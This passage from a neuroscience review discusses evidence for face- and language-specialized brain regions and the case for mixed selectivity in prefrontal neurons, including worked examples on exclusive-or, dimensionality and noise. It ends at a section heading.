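The face area might respond even more strongly to something researchers haven't shown it, however many objects they test. Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, used artificial neural networks to search for such pictures. They scanned four people for about ten hours each, showed them 185 varied images at least 20 times each, and recorded the responses of the face area, a body area and a place area. They then used networks trained to recognize objects to model each brain region's response as a weighted sum of the activity of a network's units.

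The best of 60 models predicted brain responses to new images with correlations above 0.8. When the researchers fitted a model to three people and tested it on the fourth, the average correlation was 0.82. Untrained volunteers' ratings of how face-like, body-like or place-like each picture was predicted the responses less well, with a correlation of 0.64. So the regions distinguish between pictures in ways that a category label does not capture.

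The researchers then used the models to screen millions of images and generate new ones, looking for the highest predicted responses. Every top image for the face area was obviously a face, and the top images for the other two regions were obviously bodies or places. The search covered far more images than could be tested in a scanner, and it could easily have contradicted Kanwisher's hypothesis. But the result depends on the models, which were less accurate within categories than across them (the average within-category correlation was 0.56). If a model badly underestimated the response to some unusual object, the search would have missed that object.

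Ratan Murty and colleagues started with networks already trained on object categories. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, instead trained networks from scratch on photographs of everyday scenes and the brain activity these produced in four people, with no labels for what the photographs contained. Each network learned only to predict voxel activity in one visual region. The researchers then ran the trained networks on separate photographs in which every pixel was labeled, and checked which labels matched the parts of a picture that activated each unit. The best match was "heads" in the network for the fusiform face area and "signboards" in the network for a region that responds to written words.

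These detectors appeared even though nobody had built the category into the model, so it is hard to dismiss face selectivity as a product of researchers' choice of stimuli. Khosla and Wehbe's second experiment is less favourable to a dedicated face system. They retrained the networks without any images of the preferred category, so the network for the face area never saw a face, yet most of the selectivity survived. They conclude that the face area applies a general filter for visual patterns that are typical of faces but also occur elsewhere.

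This conclusion is limited because only the networks were deprived of faces. The people in the scanner had seen faces all their lives, and their responses to other objects may reflect that experience. The result shows that the area's preference for faces can be predicted from its responses to other pictures, but not that the preference would have developed in a brain that had never seen a face. fMRI is also too slow to separate an early object code from a later face code, a sequence Shi and colleagues found in macaques, so a general filter and a dedicated face process may both operate in the same tissue.

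### Information about faces outside the face area

The best-known challenge to specialized regions concerns the weaker responses that a localizer leaves out. In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001), Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues scanned six people who viewed faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense pictures. They divided each person's scans into two halves and compared the patterns of activity between them. They counted a comparison as correct if, for example, the pattern for chairs in one half resembled the pattern for chairs in the other half more than it resembled the pattern for shoes. By this measure, 96 percent of comparisons were correct, against 50 percent expected by chance.

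The researchers then removed every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories they were comparing, and accuracy fell only to 94 percent. When they used only the voxels that responded most to faces, accuracy was still 83 percent, and better than chance for every category except shoes. They concluded that the face area is part of a larger map of object shape, in which weak responses carry information just as strong ones do. They compared this to colour vision, where a small response in the cells for yellow and blue determines whether a red looks orange or violet.

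The experiment established that information about object categories is widespread, but Kanwisher suggested in reply that the brain may not use this information, which would make the finding compatible with specialization. Haxby and colleagues acknowledged that if every part of this cortex carries information about many categories, it is unclear why damage should ever impair only face recognition. They added that nobody had shown that a lesion confined to a face-preferring region could cause such an impairment.

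Later work has made it less clear what such analyses can prove. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained one computer model on six categories of photographs from an earlier brain-imaging study. The activity of its object layer gave results consistent with both Haxby and colleagues' study and a 2002 study by Spiridon and Kanwisher that had reached the opposite conclusion. If one mechanism can produce both sets of results, pattern analysis alone cannot decide between the two theories.

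In a more direct test, Schrouff and colleagues used electrodes to record from 357 sites in the temporal lobes of eight patients, and trained a classifier to distinguish human faces from everything else. When they excluded the face-selective sites, the classifier did better than chance in only two patients. This suggests that the other sites carry little information about faces that the face-selective sites lack. But each patient had only a few dozen electrodes, which could easily miss a weak signal spread over a large area.

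In *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, Jacques, Jonas and colleagues (2026) showed a much larger sample of 140 patients six pictures a second, every fifth one a face. Faces therefore appeared 1.2 times a second, so brain activity that repeated at that rate was specific to faces, while activity that repeated six times a second was a response to pictures in general. Of 8,278 recording sites in grey matter or the inner temporal lobe, 441 responded more to faces than to objects. These sites stretched from the occipital lobe at the back of the brain almost to the tip of the temporal lobe in both hemispheres, but were more common in the right.

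These results are evidence for specialized tissue, but against a single face centre. Only about 5 percent of the sites preferred faces, and 38 percent of those showed no detectable response to other objects. Near the front of the temporal lobe, about 80 percent of the face-preferring sites showed no such response. This is a much sharper division than the twofold difference in fMRI, although the signal at each site still combines the activity of many neurons.

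Jacques and colleagues criticize a different assumption, that the brain recognizes a face in stages, with each region passing its result to the next. They found that face-selective activity began at about the same time in all the regions they recorded from, roughly 100 milliseconds after a face appeared. Schrouff and colleagues had found successive delays of 33 and 13 milliseconds from the back of the fusiform gyrus to the front, and selectivity that fell rather than rose in that direction. Jacques and colleagues' result carries more weight because their sample was larger, but the two teams used different tasks and electrodes, and the disagreement remains unresolved. Both teams found face-selective regions, and they disagree about how those regions work together.

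Another criticism is that "face", "body" and "place" may be the wrong terms for describing the visual cortex. Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024), in *Distributed representations of behavior-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, replaced them with 66 continuous dimensions, such as how animal-related, round or thin an object is. They derived the dimensions from 4.7 million judgments in which people picked the odd one out of a set of objects, then used them to predict three people's brain responses to 8,740 images. Throughout the visual system, the dimensions predicted the responses better than categories did.

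Even in this framework, the specialized regions stand out, because a few dimensions dominate the responses of the face and body areas, while early visual areas respond to many more. The face and body areas differ from each other mainly in a single "head-related" dimension. Contier and colleagues describe category selectivity as a special case, in which tuning that is broad in most of the visual cortex becomes unusually narrow. On this account, the face area's selectivity is real but lies at one end of a continuum, and a theory that describes only such regions leaves out most of the visual cortex.

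### The language network

Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) argue in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* that language has its own network, which consists mainly of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. If so, specialization is not limited to vision, which might be unusual because evolution had a long time to shape it and its inputs come in natural kinds such as faces. Language is more abstract and much more recent.

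Researchers can find the language network in each person with a few minutes of scanning. The person reads or hears sentences, such as "nobody could have predicted the earthquake", and strings of pronounceable nonwords. Both involve letters or speech sounds, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The voxels that respond more to the sentences than to the nonwords make up the network. Other contrasts, such as speech in a familiar language and the same speech played backwards, identify much the same areas. A map based on 806 people shows the same general layout, but the exact position and size of the areas differ from person to person. Each person's areas change little over several years.

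These individual differences help explain why earlier researchers disagreed. Most early studies aligned many brains by their anatomy and then averaged them. Language areas lie next to areas with other functions, so a voxel at given coordinates may belong to the language network in one person and to a different network in another. The average then appears to show one area that handles both language and, say, mental arithmetic. Fedorenko and colleagues think this produced many claims that language shares brain areas with other functions. They also blame the habit of reasoning about "Broca's area", an anatomical location that includes several functionally different areas.

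When researchers locate the language network in each person individually, they find that it responds to language in almost any form. It responds to speech, writing and sign language, both when people understand sentences and when they produce them by speaking or typing. Its response to language is at least twice as strong as its response to any other input or task researchers have compared. Music, which also has a hierarchical structure, does not engage it. It responds little or not at all when people do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles, read computer code, hold things in working memory, look at faces or gestures, or work out what somebody else is thinking.

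Evidence from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, also supports specialization. People whose damage is mostly confined to the language areas may lose much of their ability to use language but can still do mathematics, reason, appreciate music and understand other people's intentions. The loss of a general mental resource does not easily explain this pattern, since a logic puzzle is at least as demanding as an ordinary sentence. Judging the meaning of pictures activates the language areas somewhat in healthy people, but patients with severe aphasia can do it normally, so the activation does not show that the task needs these areas.

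The lesion evidence is less precise than the imaging. Doctors have rarely mapped a patient's language network before a stroke, so it is usually unclear which functional areas the damage destroyed. People often recover fairly quickly from small lesions, and lasting aphasia usually requires extensive damage. Fedorenko and colleagues infer that the network has some redundancy and that the rear part of the temporal lobe is the hardest to replace. A child whose left hemisphere is damaged early can develop a language network in the right hemisphere instead and have no noticeable difficulty with language.

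The language network does not seem to be divided into more specialized parts. Fedorenko and colleagues find no separate areas for syntax, the rules for combining words, and for the meanings of individual words, though neuroscientists have repeatedly proposed them. Every area in the network responds more to real words than to nonwords, which suggests that it retrieves word meanings. Every area also responds more to "The flumpy blork was clooding in the meaves" than to an unordered list of nonwords, which suggests that it registers grammar even without meaning. Analyses of voxel patterns and recordings from electrodes inside the brain have not separated the two functions either. Every population of neurons in the network that helps to combine words also processes the meanings of single words.

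The language network handles only part of what people call language. It responds as strongly to a list of unrelated sentences as to a connected story, so following a story must depend on other networks. Fedorenko and colleagues therefore call "language" a convenient shorthand for what the network does. They also dropped an area in the angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe, from their original network after finding that it responded strongly to meaningful pictures and was not sensitive to complex syntax.

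### Is the language network a natural kind?

A natural kind is a grouping that exists in the world whether or not anyone finds it useful, such as gold. Fedorenko and colleagues apply the term to the language network because its areas respond alike and work together. They point out that researchers can identify the same network without any language task, by looking for areas whose activity rises and falls together.

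Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) reject this claim in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, a letter to the journal that published the review. They find it implausible that the language network would still understand language if it were cut out, put in a vat and fed text. They propose that the supposed language areas are parts of the auditory cortex and well-connected hubs, which coordinate a changing set of regions across the whole brain. In their view, these areas look specialized because the brain uses them so often for language.

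Fedorenko and colleagues do not believe that language comprehension as a whole happens in one place, though imagining the language network in a vat is a good test of that idea. In their account, perceptual areas pass words to the language network, and other networks supply knowledge about the world and other minds. A language network in a vat might therefore work out who did what to whom in a joke without understanding why it is funny.

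Drijvers and colleagues also call the method circular because researchers define the network by its response to language and then report that it responds to language. Fedorenko and colleagues published a separate reply to the letter in 2025, but their original review already provides much of the answer. They use one part of the data to find the network and another to measure its response, so chance fluctuations cannot produce the result. More importantly, the localizer guarantees only that the chosen voxels respond more to sentences than to nonwords, which leaves open whether they also respond to music or arithmetic. The same voxels would have responded to music or arithmetic if either shared its machinery with language.

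The objection about averaging is stronger. A reported response averages many voxels, some of which become more active while others become less active, so a result near zero could hide small groups of voxels that respond to music or mathematics. Drijvers and colleagues say that when researchers analyse particular aspects of language separately, such as different syntactic forms, the activity extends over the entire brain. They also object that isolated sentences on a screen are a poor substitute for conversation, with its gestures, facial expressions and shared surroundings. Fedorenko and colleagues cite studies showing that the network is also active during stories, dialogues and films, but a localizer is not designed to find what else those activities require.

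Widespread activity during conversation does not by itself undermine specialization. A region may be active because the conversation is about food, or because the listener is trying to guess the speaker's mood, and it may do the same work when nobody is speaking. To show that language itself is distributed, critics would need to find regions outside the language network that respond to language far more than to other things, or whose loss causes aphasia but leaves thought intact. If the network were largely auditory cortex serving many purposes, as critics suggest, it should also respond to music, and it does not.

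The evidence supports a network that is highly selective for language, but it does not require calling that network a "natural kind". Finding a cluster of areas with similar responses, strong connections and a shared role in aphasia is a discovery about the brain, whatever the cluster is called. Fedorenko and colleagues say their argument does not depend on sharp borders, and their revision of the angular gyrus shows that deciding which areas belong to the network is a judgment based on several criteria.

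### How much specialization survives

Specialization is best supported at the scale of regions and networks, and for a short list of functions. Khosla and Wehbe trained a network on voxels from the whole ventral visual stream, a pathway along the underside of the brain that is important for recognizing objects, and found selectivity mainly for faces, bodies, text and food. They found no voxels or regions selective for the thousands of other entries in their dictionary of visual concepts. Since the cortex apparently has no area for chairs, for example, the success of the localizer method in finding a face area is no reason to expect a region for every named mental category.

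The boundaries of a specialized region may also be less clear than they look on a diagram. Kanwisher accepts that the fusiform face area might be an "archipelago" of separate patches. She thinks it would still be a distinct system, just as the Hawaiian islands are a distinct group, but that the case would weaken if the patches were thoroughly mixed with others or if the border were an arbitrary point on a gradient. Jacques and colleagues found face-selective sites scattered along much of the temporal lobe, which suggests that for faces, as for language, a set of patches is a better unit than any single patch.

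The idea that a specialized region does its job largely on its own has held up less well. Cocuzza, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed network flows generate localized category selectivity in human visual cortex*, used scans of 352 people at rest to estimate how strongly each cortical region is connected to the others. They then predicted a region's response to faces, bodies, places or tools by adding up the activity of other regions, weighted by connection strength. Activity from the primary visual cortex alone was enough to produce category selectivity, and activity from the whole cortex increased it. Because the connection strengths are statistical estimates from resting activity, not direct measurements of nerve fibres, the result shows only that long-range connections could produce the face area's selectivity.

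Stimulation provides more direct evidence that face regions depend on each other. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes a single patient in whom a current applied to any of four face-selective regions reduced face selectivity in distant ones, including regions in the opposite hemisphere. The effect ran both forwards and backwards along the temporal lobe. These distant effects make the reports of distorted faces harder to interpret, because a current in the fusiform gyrus may change what a patient sees partly by affecting other regions.

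None of this evidence shows that single neurons are specialized. Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded cells that responded to places even at face-selective sites. Similarly, the language network is selective for language as a whole, but its smallest measurable parts handle both words and grammar.

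## The case for mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

A face-selective region can have a recognizable specialty even if some of its cells also respond to places. In much of the prefrontal cortex, it is hard to name a specialty for single cells or for the tissue around them. One neuron may respond to a picture only under a certain rule, while its neighbour responds to a different picture just before a movement. Physiologists have often seen such cells but have mostly analysed cells that are easier to describe. *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) argues that the cells with mixed responses make complex behaviour possible.

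Fusi and colleagues argue, in part, that the prefrontal cortex has too few neurons for each to serve only one task. When a monkey learns a demanding task, about 40 percent of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons take part, so without sharing neurons between tasks, the monkey would run out after two or three. This doesn't explain why a neuron would combine several variables within one task. To explain that, Fusi and colleagues consider what other neurons can extract from the mixture.

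### Linear and nonlinear mixing

Mixed selectivity is linear if the effects of the variables add up. The earlier example, a neuron that fires in proportion to *m* + *c*, is linear because a given change in motion changes its firing rate by the same amount whatever the colour. Mixed selectivity is nonlinear if the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, as in a neuron that responds to a tone only when a picture accompanies it.

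Fusi and colleagues judge a population of neurons by what a linear readout can do with it, meaning a downstream cell that compares a weighted sum of firing rates with a threshold. They chose this simple standard because information is of little use to the next stage of processing unless that stage can read it. The retina, for example, already contains all the information a person needs to recognize an object, but only a long chain of visual areas can extract it.

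Suppose a tone is either quiet (*a* = 0) or loud (*a* = 1), and a picture is either faint (*b* = 0) or vivid (*b* = 1). One pure neuron fires at the rate *r*₁ = *a* and another at the rate *r*₂ = *b*. A task can require an animal to respond in any subset of the four conditions, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible groupings. A linear readout of the two neurons can produce 14 of them. It can respond always or never (2 groupings), in exactly one condition (4), in all but one (4), or according to the tone alone or the picture alone (4).

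The two it cannot produce are exclusive-or and its opposite. Exclusive-or means responding if the tone is loud or the picture is vivid, but not if both are true. The readout responds when *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ is greater than a threshold *θ*. To stay silent when the tone is quiet and the picture faint, it needs a threshold of at least zero. To respond to a loud tone alone, it needs *w*₁ > *θ*, and to respond to a vivid picture alone, it needs *w*₂ > *θ*. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*θ*, and therefore greater than *θ*, so any weights that meet these conditions also make the readout respond when the tone is loud and the picture vivid.

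A third neuron that fires only when the tone is loud and the picture is vivid, *r*₃ = *ab*, solves the problem:

| Condition | *r*₁ = *a* | *r*₂ = *b* | *r*₃ = *ab* | *r*₁ + *r*₂ − 2*r*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet tone, faint picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loud tone, faint picture | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quiet tone, vivid picture | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loud tone, vivid picture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of one half, the sum in the last column gives exclusive-or, and reversing all the signs gives its opposite. The readout can now produce all 16 groupings of the four conditions, because its three weights and adjustable threshold are enough in this case to produce any pattern of responses.

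A linear mixture would not have helped. If the third neuron fired at the rate *r*₃ = *a* + *b*, the weighted sum would be

*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *w*₃(*a* + *b*) = (*w*₁ + *w*₃)*a* + (*w*₂ + *w*₃)*b*,

which a readout of the two pure neurons could already produce with different weights. Plotting the firing rates of the three neurons along three axes shows the same thing. With a linear third neuron, the four conditions lie on a flat sheet, with the two that need a response at opposite corners of a parallelogram, and no plane can separate them from the other two. The nonlinear neuron lifts one corner off the sheet. The four points then form a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any of them from the rest.

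A brain with only pure neurons at one stage could still compute exclusive-or in two steps, but the cells at the second step would have to respond to combinations such as "loud and vivid", which would make them nonlinearly mixed. Any such circuit must mix its inputs somewhere. In principle, this could happen inside single neurons, whose branching dendrites may combine inputs nonlinearly before the cell fires. If all the mixing happened there, recordings of firing rates would show little nonlinear mixing.

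Neurons can acquire varied mixed selectivity simply by receiving several signals through random connections and responding nonlinearly to their sum. This may explain why the responses look so disorderly. The variety matters as much as the nonlinearity, because a thousand copies of the *ab* neuron would give a readout no more groupings than one copy would.

### Counting dimensions

The dimensionality of a set of responses is the smallest number of coordinate axes needed to specify all of them. Each condition gives one point in the space of firing rates, so the parallelogram has two dimensions and the tetrahedron has three. Fusi and colleagues add one for the distance of the whole figure from the origin, bringing the totals to three and four. Counted this way, dimensionality can equal but not exceed the number of conditions, however many neurons a researcher records.

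Pure selectivity keeps the dimensionality of neural activity far below its maximum. Apart from a constant offset, neurons that encode one variable with *k* values contribute at most *k* − 1 dimensions. Two such groups, plus one dimension for the offset, reach at most 2*k* − 1, while the two variables have *k*² combinations. For two variables with ten values each, that is 19 dimensions out of a possible 100. Neurons that mix the variables linearly do not increase this number.

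Measuring dimensionality in a real brain is harder because a neuron never fires in exactly the same way twice. This random variation pushes the points off any flat sheet, so a naive count would always give the maximum dimensionality. One remedy is to use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the responses vary most, then count only those whose variance exceeds the noise.

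Another method estimates dimensionality by counting the groupings a linear readout can produce. A researcher trains a readout on each possible yes-or-no grouping of the conditions, then tests it on trials left out of the training. A grouping that depended on noise will fail the test. If *N* groupings succeed, the estimated dimensionality is *d* = log₂ *N*. This formula is only approximate for small cases. For the tetrahedron it correctly gives log₂ 16 = 4, but for the two pure neurons it gives log₂ 14, or about 3.8, when the true figure is 3. Because the number of groupings grows exponentially with dimensionality, a few extra dimensions let a readout produce many more of them.

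### Mixed selectivity in a memory task

The main evidence that the prefrontal cortex works like this comes from Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. They analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four objects, waited, saw one of the remaining three and waited again. In some blocks of 100 to 150 trials, it then had to recognize the sequence by releasing a bar when the same one appeared. In other blocks, it had to recall the sequence by looking at the two objects in the right order when shown three. There were 24 conditions, given four possible first objects, three possible second objects for each and two kinds of test.

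Many of the neurons had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One responded to object C when it came first, more strongly in recognition blocks than in recall blocks. Another responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in recall blocks and only after object C.

To find out how much information the mixtures carried, Rigotti and colleagues removed each neuron's pure selectivity. For the type of test, they added noise to the data until every neuron had the same average response in recognition and recall, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. No neuron was then selective for the type of test by the usual standard. A linear decoder identified the type of test no better than chance early in the trial, but its accuracy rose steadily as the monkey saw more objects, towards the nearly perfect accuracy it had with the intact data. Accuracy was also higher with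 more neurons. The results were similar for the identity of each object.

This is possible because a threshold can classify most conditions correctly even when the weighted sum of the neurons has the same average for both types of test. Suppose the sum in recognition blocks is 1 for three of the objects and −3 for the fourth, while in recall blocks it is −1 for those three and 3 for the fourth. Both averages are zero, yet a threshold at zero identifies the type of test correctly for three objects out of four. With more conditions, the misclassified ones can make up a smaller share of the total, which fits the rise in accuracy during the trial.

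The researchers then estimated dimensionality by counting groupings. After the second object, dimensionality approached the maximum of 24, so a linear readout could produce nearly all of the 2²⁴ groupings, or about 17 million. A simulated population of pure neurons with the same amount of noise stayed below 8 dimensions, which allow at most 256 groupings. To reach the maximum, Rigotti and colleagues had to enlarge the sample with artificial neurons, made by swapping the object labels on real ones. They checked that this did not itself add dimensions, but the figure of 24 is an extrapolation from 237 cells. The typical neuron was active in many of the 24 conditions, so they also ruled out the possibility that each neuron responded to just one.

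In the recall task, which has 12 conditions, dimensionality was close to 12 when the monkeys answered correctly and significantly lower when they made mistakes. This comparison was limited to that task and to the 121 neurons with enough error trials. A decoder could identify both objects equally well on correct and error trials, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten what they saw. The difference in dimensionality remained when the researchers subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response, and almost disappeared when they subtracted the nonlinear part. They interpret this to mean that the brain still had the information on error trials, but no longer in a form that the next stage of processing could use.

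The finding is a correlation, and a lapse of attention could both cause the error and disturb the mixing. Rigotti and colleagues argue that nonlinear mixed selectivity is more fragile than pure selectivity, because signals unrelated to the task disrupt it more easily. A similar result comes from mice that had to decide which way to turn by combining an earlier cue with a later one in an exclusive-or. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that exclusive-or information per cell in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, was 86 percent lower on error trials.

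### Relevant and irrelevant evidence in one population

Rigotti and colleagues show that a mixed population can support many responses, but an animal must also choose the right one for the situation. *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) studied this choice in two monkeys. Each monkey watched a cloud of moving red and green dots, and a cue told it whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour. It answered by looking at one of two targets. The strength of the motion and colour signals varied from trial to trial, and the irrelevant signal had only a weak effect on the monkeys' choices.

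A popular explanation was that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. To test this, Mante and colleagues recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small clusters of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps to control eye movements. Single neurons typically reflected a mixture of the coming choice, the motion, the colour and the cue, so the researchers looked for directions in the activity of the whole population. To reduce noise, they kept only the 12 principal components along which activity varied most. Within these, they used regression to find one direction for each of the four variables, and made the four directions perpendicular to one another.

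These directions define a four-dimensional subspace, which consists of all the activity patterns that combinations of them can produce. The full space has one dimension for each recorded unit. As in the earlier two-neuron example, each direction may involve every neuron and still carry one kind of information.

Irrelevant evidence reached the prefrontal cortex. Strong motion shifted the population's activity further along the motion direction when the monkey was judging colour than moderate motion did when it was judging motion. Yet the strong, irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choice. The same population apparently both selected the relevant evidence and accumulated it. The colour results were ambiguous in one of the two monkeys because the direction for colour closely resembled the direction for choice. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional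 dynamic encoding during decision-making*, used a different method and again found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information in prefrontal activity.

To learn how a single population could select evidence, Mante and colleagues trained a simulated network on the same task. The network stored its developing choice as a position along a line in its activity space. Each piece of evidence pushed the activity off the line, and the connections between units then brought it back. In the motion context, the activity returned to a point further along the line after a push from motion, but to where it had started after a push from colour. In the colour context, the reverse happened. The monkeys' brains may select evidence differently. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, found two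 mechanisms that fitted prefrontal responses equally well. In one, context changes how the prefrontal neurons affect each other, and in the other it subtly changes their inputs.

Like a module, a subspace keeps one kind of information apart from others. But it has no location of its own, so ordinary brain damage cannot destroy it alone. A lesion that destroyed the motion direction would also destroy the colour direction.

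This result is also in some tension with the case for nonlinear mixing. The directions for motion, colour and choice were much the same in both contexts. If context had rotated them, single neurons would have shown strong nonlinear interactions between context and the other variables, but Mante and colleagues found little evidence of such interactions. The population they recorded looks fairly orderly, with a few stable directions, while the one Rigotti and colleagues describe looks almost as varied as it could be.

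### Generalization

An orderly code can reduce the number of examples a readout needs to learn a task, an advantage that counting groupings does not measure. Fusi and colleagues give the example of an animal judging whether a sound is louder in its left or right ear. Only the difference between the ears matters, so a readout that receives just this difference will need fewer examples than one that receives both signals with all their variation. High dimensionality lets a readout learn many distinctions, including useless ones. Fusi and colleagues accept that when a task depends on a single variable, neurons specialized for that variable are best.

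If the toy example had one neuron for each of the four conditions, firing only in that condition, a linear readout could produce all 16 groupings. But a readout trained to distinguish loud from quiet tones with only faint pictures would do no better than chance when tested with vivid ones, because the two neurons it learned to rely on would be silent. With the pure neurons *r*₁ and *r*₂, a readout trained the same way would be right every time, because a loud tone has the same effect whatever the picture.

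Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call a variable "abstract" if a decoder can generalize in this way to conditions it wasn't trained on. They point out that a population can have both advantages if its arrangement is orderly but slightly distorted. If the third neuron in the toy example fires half as strongly, so that *r*₃ = *ab*/2, all 16 groupings remain available, because the readout can double its weight on that neuron. A decoder trained to distinguish loud from quiet tones with either kind of picture also succeeds with the other kind, if it places its boundary midway between the two training conditions.

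They looked for this arrangement in two monkeys that learned to respond to four abstract images by releasing a button or continuing to hold it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After every 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and the rewards changed without warning, so the monkeys had to work out which of two contexts they were in. Once they had experienced the change with one or more images, they performed above chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context, which showed that they were inferring the context.

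The team recorded 629 neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex and 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways. For most of these divisions, a decoder could tell the two groups apart from the activity in each area just before an image appeared. The average accuracy across divisions, which Bernardi and colleagues use as a measure of dimensionality, was between 70 and 75 percent, significantly more than a perfectly orderly code would allow. But very few divisions were abstract. The ones that generalized best were the context and whether the previous trial had brought a reward, in all three areas, and the previous action, in the two frontal areas.

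The way the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex represented context changed within a trial. After an image appeared, a decoder could still identify the context from the region's activity with about 90 percent accuracy, but it could no longer generalize to new conditions, a change that a conventional decoding study would have missed.

On error trials, generalization for context fell by 7 to 11 percentage points in the three areas. Ordinary decoding of context also fell, by 5 to 7 points on average, but this drop varied too much to exclude chance. Because the two drops were close in size, the contrast between the measures is weaker than the lack of a significant change in decoding suggests. In a commentary on an early version of the paper, Cody Walters (2020) asked how one can distinguish context from time when trials of the same context are grouped in blocks. The contexts alternated many times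 in each experiment, so a slow drift in activity could not easily explain the result, but trials within a block are still closer in time than trials in different blocks.

### Noise

Mixing may also have a benefit unrelated to exclusive-or. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, argue that it makes messages between noisy neurons more reliable. A receiver errs when noise makes the response to one stimulus look like the response to another, so the responses should be as different as possible for the energy the neurons use.

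Suppose stimuli are squares or triangles, coloured red or blue. A pure code has one neuron for each shape and one for each colour. A red square activates two of the four neurons, and changing its shape turns one off and another on. A mixed code has one neuron for each combination of shape and colour. A red square activates only one of these four neurons, but changing its shape still turns one off and another on. The mixed code therefore separates the two stimuli equally well with half the activity.

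More generally, let stimuli have *K* features, and let each neuron respond to a particular combination of *O* of them. Johnston and colleagues measure energy as the sum of the squared firing rates, and show that

(smallest distance between responses)² ÷ energy = 2*O*/*K*.

Mixing therefore always increases separation per unit of energy. In many cases, mixed codes make orders of magnitude fewer errors than pure codes with the same number of spikes, because large random fluctuations are much rarer than small ones.

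Codes that mix more features need more neurons. With six features that take ten values each, a pure code needs 60 neurons, a code for pairs of features needs 1,500, and a code for complete combinations needs a million. The code for complete combinations also generalizes worst, because its responses to different stimuli don't overlap. Resistance to noise and generalization thus favour different amounts of mixing, and neither requires the maximum. Still, the argument could explain why neurons mix variables in sensory and motor areas, and why Johnston and colleagues find mixing even where it does not help a linear readout to guide behaviour.

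### How much nonlinear mixing is there?

If nonlinear mixing exists to support complex tasks, it should increase when an animal learns one. Dang, Jaffe and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Emergence of Non-Linear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training*, using recordings from six monkeys. Before training, the monkeys only looked at the screen while two stimuli appeared one after the other. Four then learned to report whether the two stimuli matched in location, in shape or in both. The researchers recorded more than a thousand neurons at each stage of the location and shape tasks. They called a neuron nonlinearly mixed if a statistical test showed that its preference for a location or shape depended on whether the stimulus was a match.

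In the location task, the proportion of such neurons, measured during the second stimulus, rose from 6.2 percent before training to 12.3 percent after. The largest increase, from 8.2 to 21.8 percent, was in the middle of the upper prefrontal cortex. In the shape task, the proportion hardly changed (from 5.8 to 6.7 percent), but the proportion of neurons with pure selectivity, measured during the following delay, rose from 9.0 to 22.6 percent. Estimated dimensionality showed a similar difference between the tasks, rising from 5.7 to 10.3 for location and staying at 2.7 for shape.

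The lowest of these proportions may mean there was no nonlinear mixing. The test used a 5 percent threshold, so about one in twenty neurons would pass it by chance, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that chance may explain many of their classifications. But testing neurons one at a time can also miss weak interactions that add up across a population. That is less likely to explain the shape results, because the population measure did not rise either.

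Having to remember both location and shape did not increase nonlinear mixing for shape. Mixing also did not fall on error trials, whereas Rigotti and colleagues found that it did. Dang and colleagues caution that they could easily have missed a decline, because they had few error trials and found little nonlinear mixing even on correct ones. In most comparisons, groups of nonlinearly selective neurons carried about as much information as equal-sized groups of other selective neurons.

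Differences between the tasks may account for part of the disagreement. Rigotti and colleagues' monkeys had to combine two objects, their order and the type of test to produce a response. In Dang and colleagues' tasks, once a monkey knew whether the stimuli matched, their location or shape made no difference to the answer, so the monkeys did not need the interaction that the researchers measured. Still, some theorists had expected training to produce nonlinear mixing even when a task did not require it, and the shape results count against that.

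Nonlinear mixing varies both between and within cognitive areas. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found that it was more frequent in the prefrontal cortex than in the parietal cortex during a working memory task. Within the prefrontal cortex, it seems to depend on the kind of information, the location and the task, and many neurons are selective for only one variable. The existence of these neurons does not show whether they form a distinct group or lie at one end of a continuum.

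### Why reports of high and low dimensionality need not conflict

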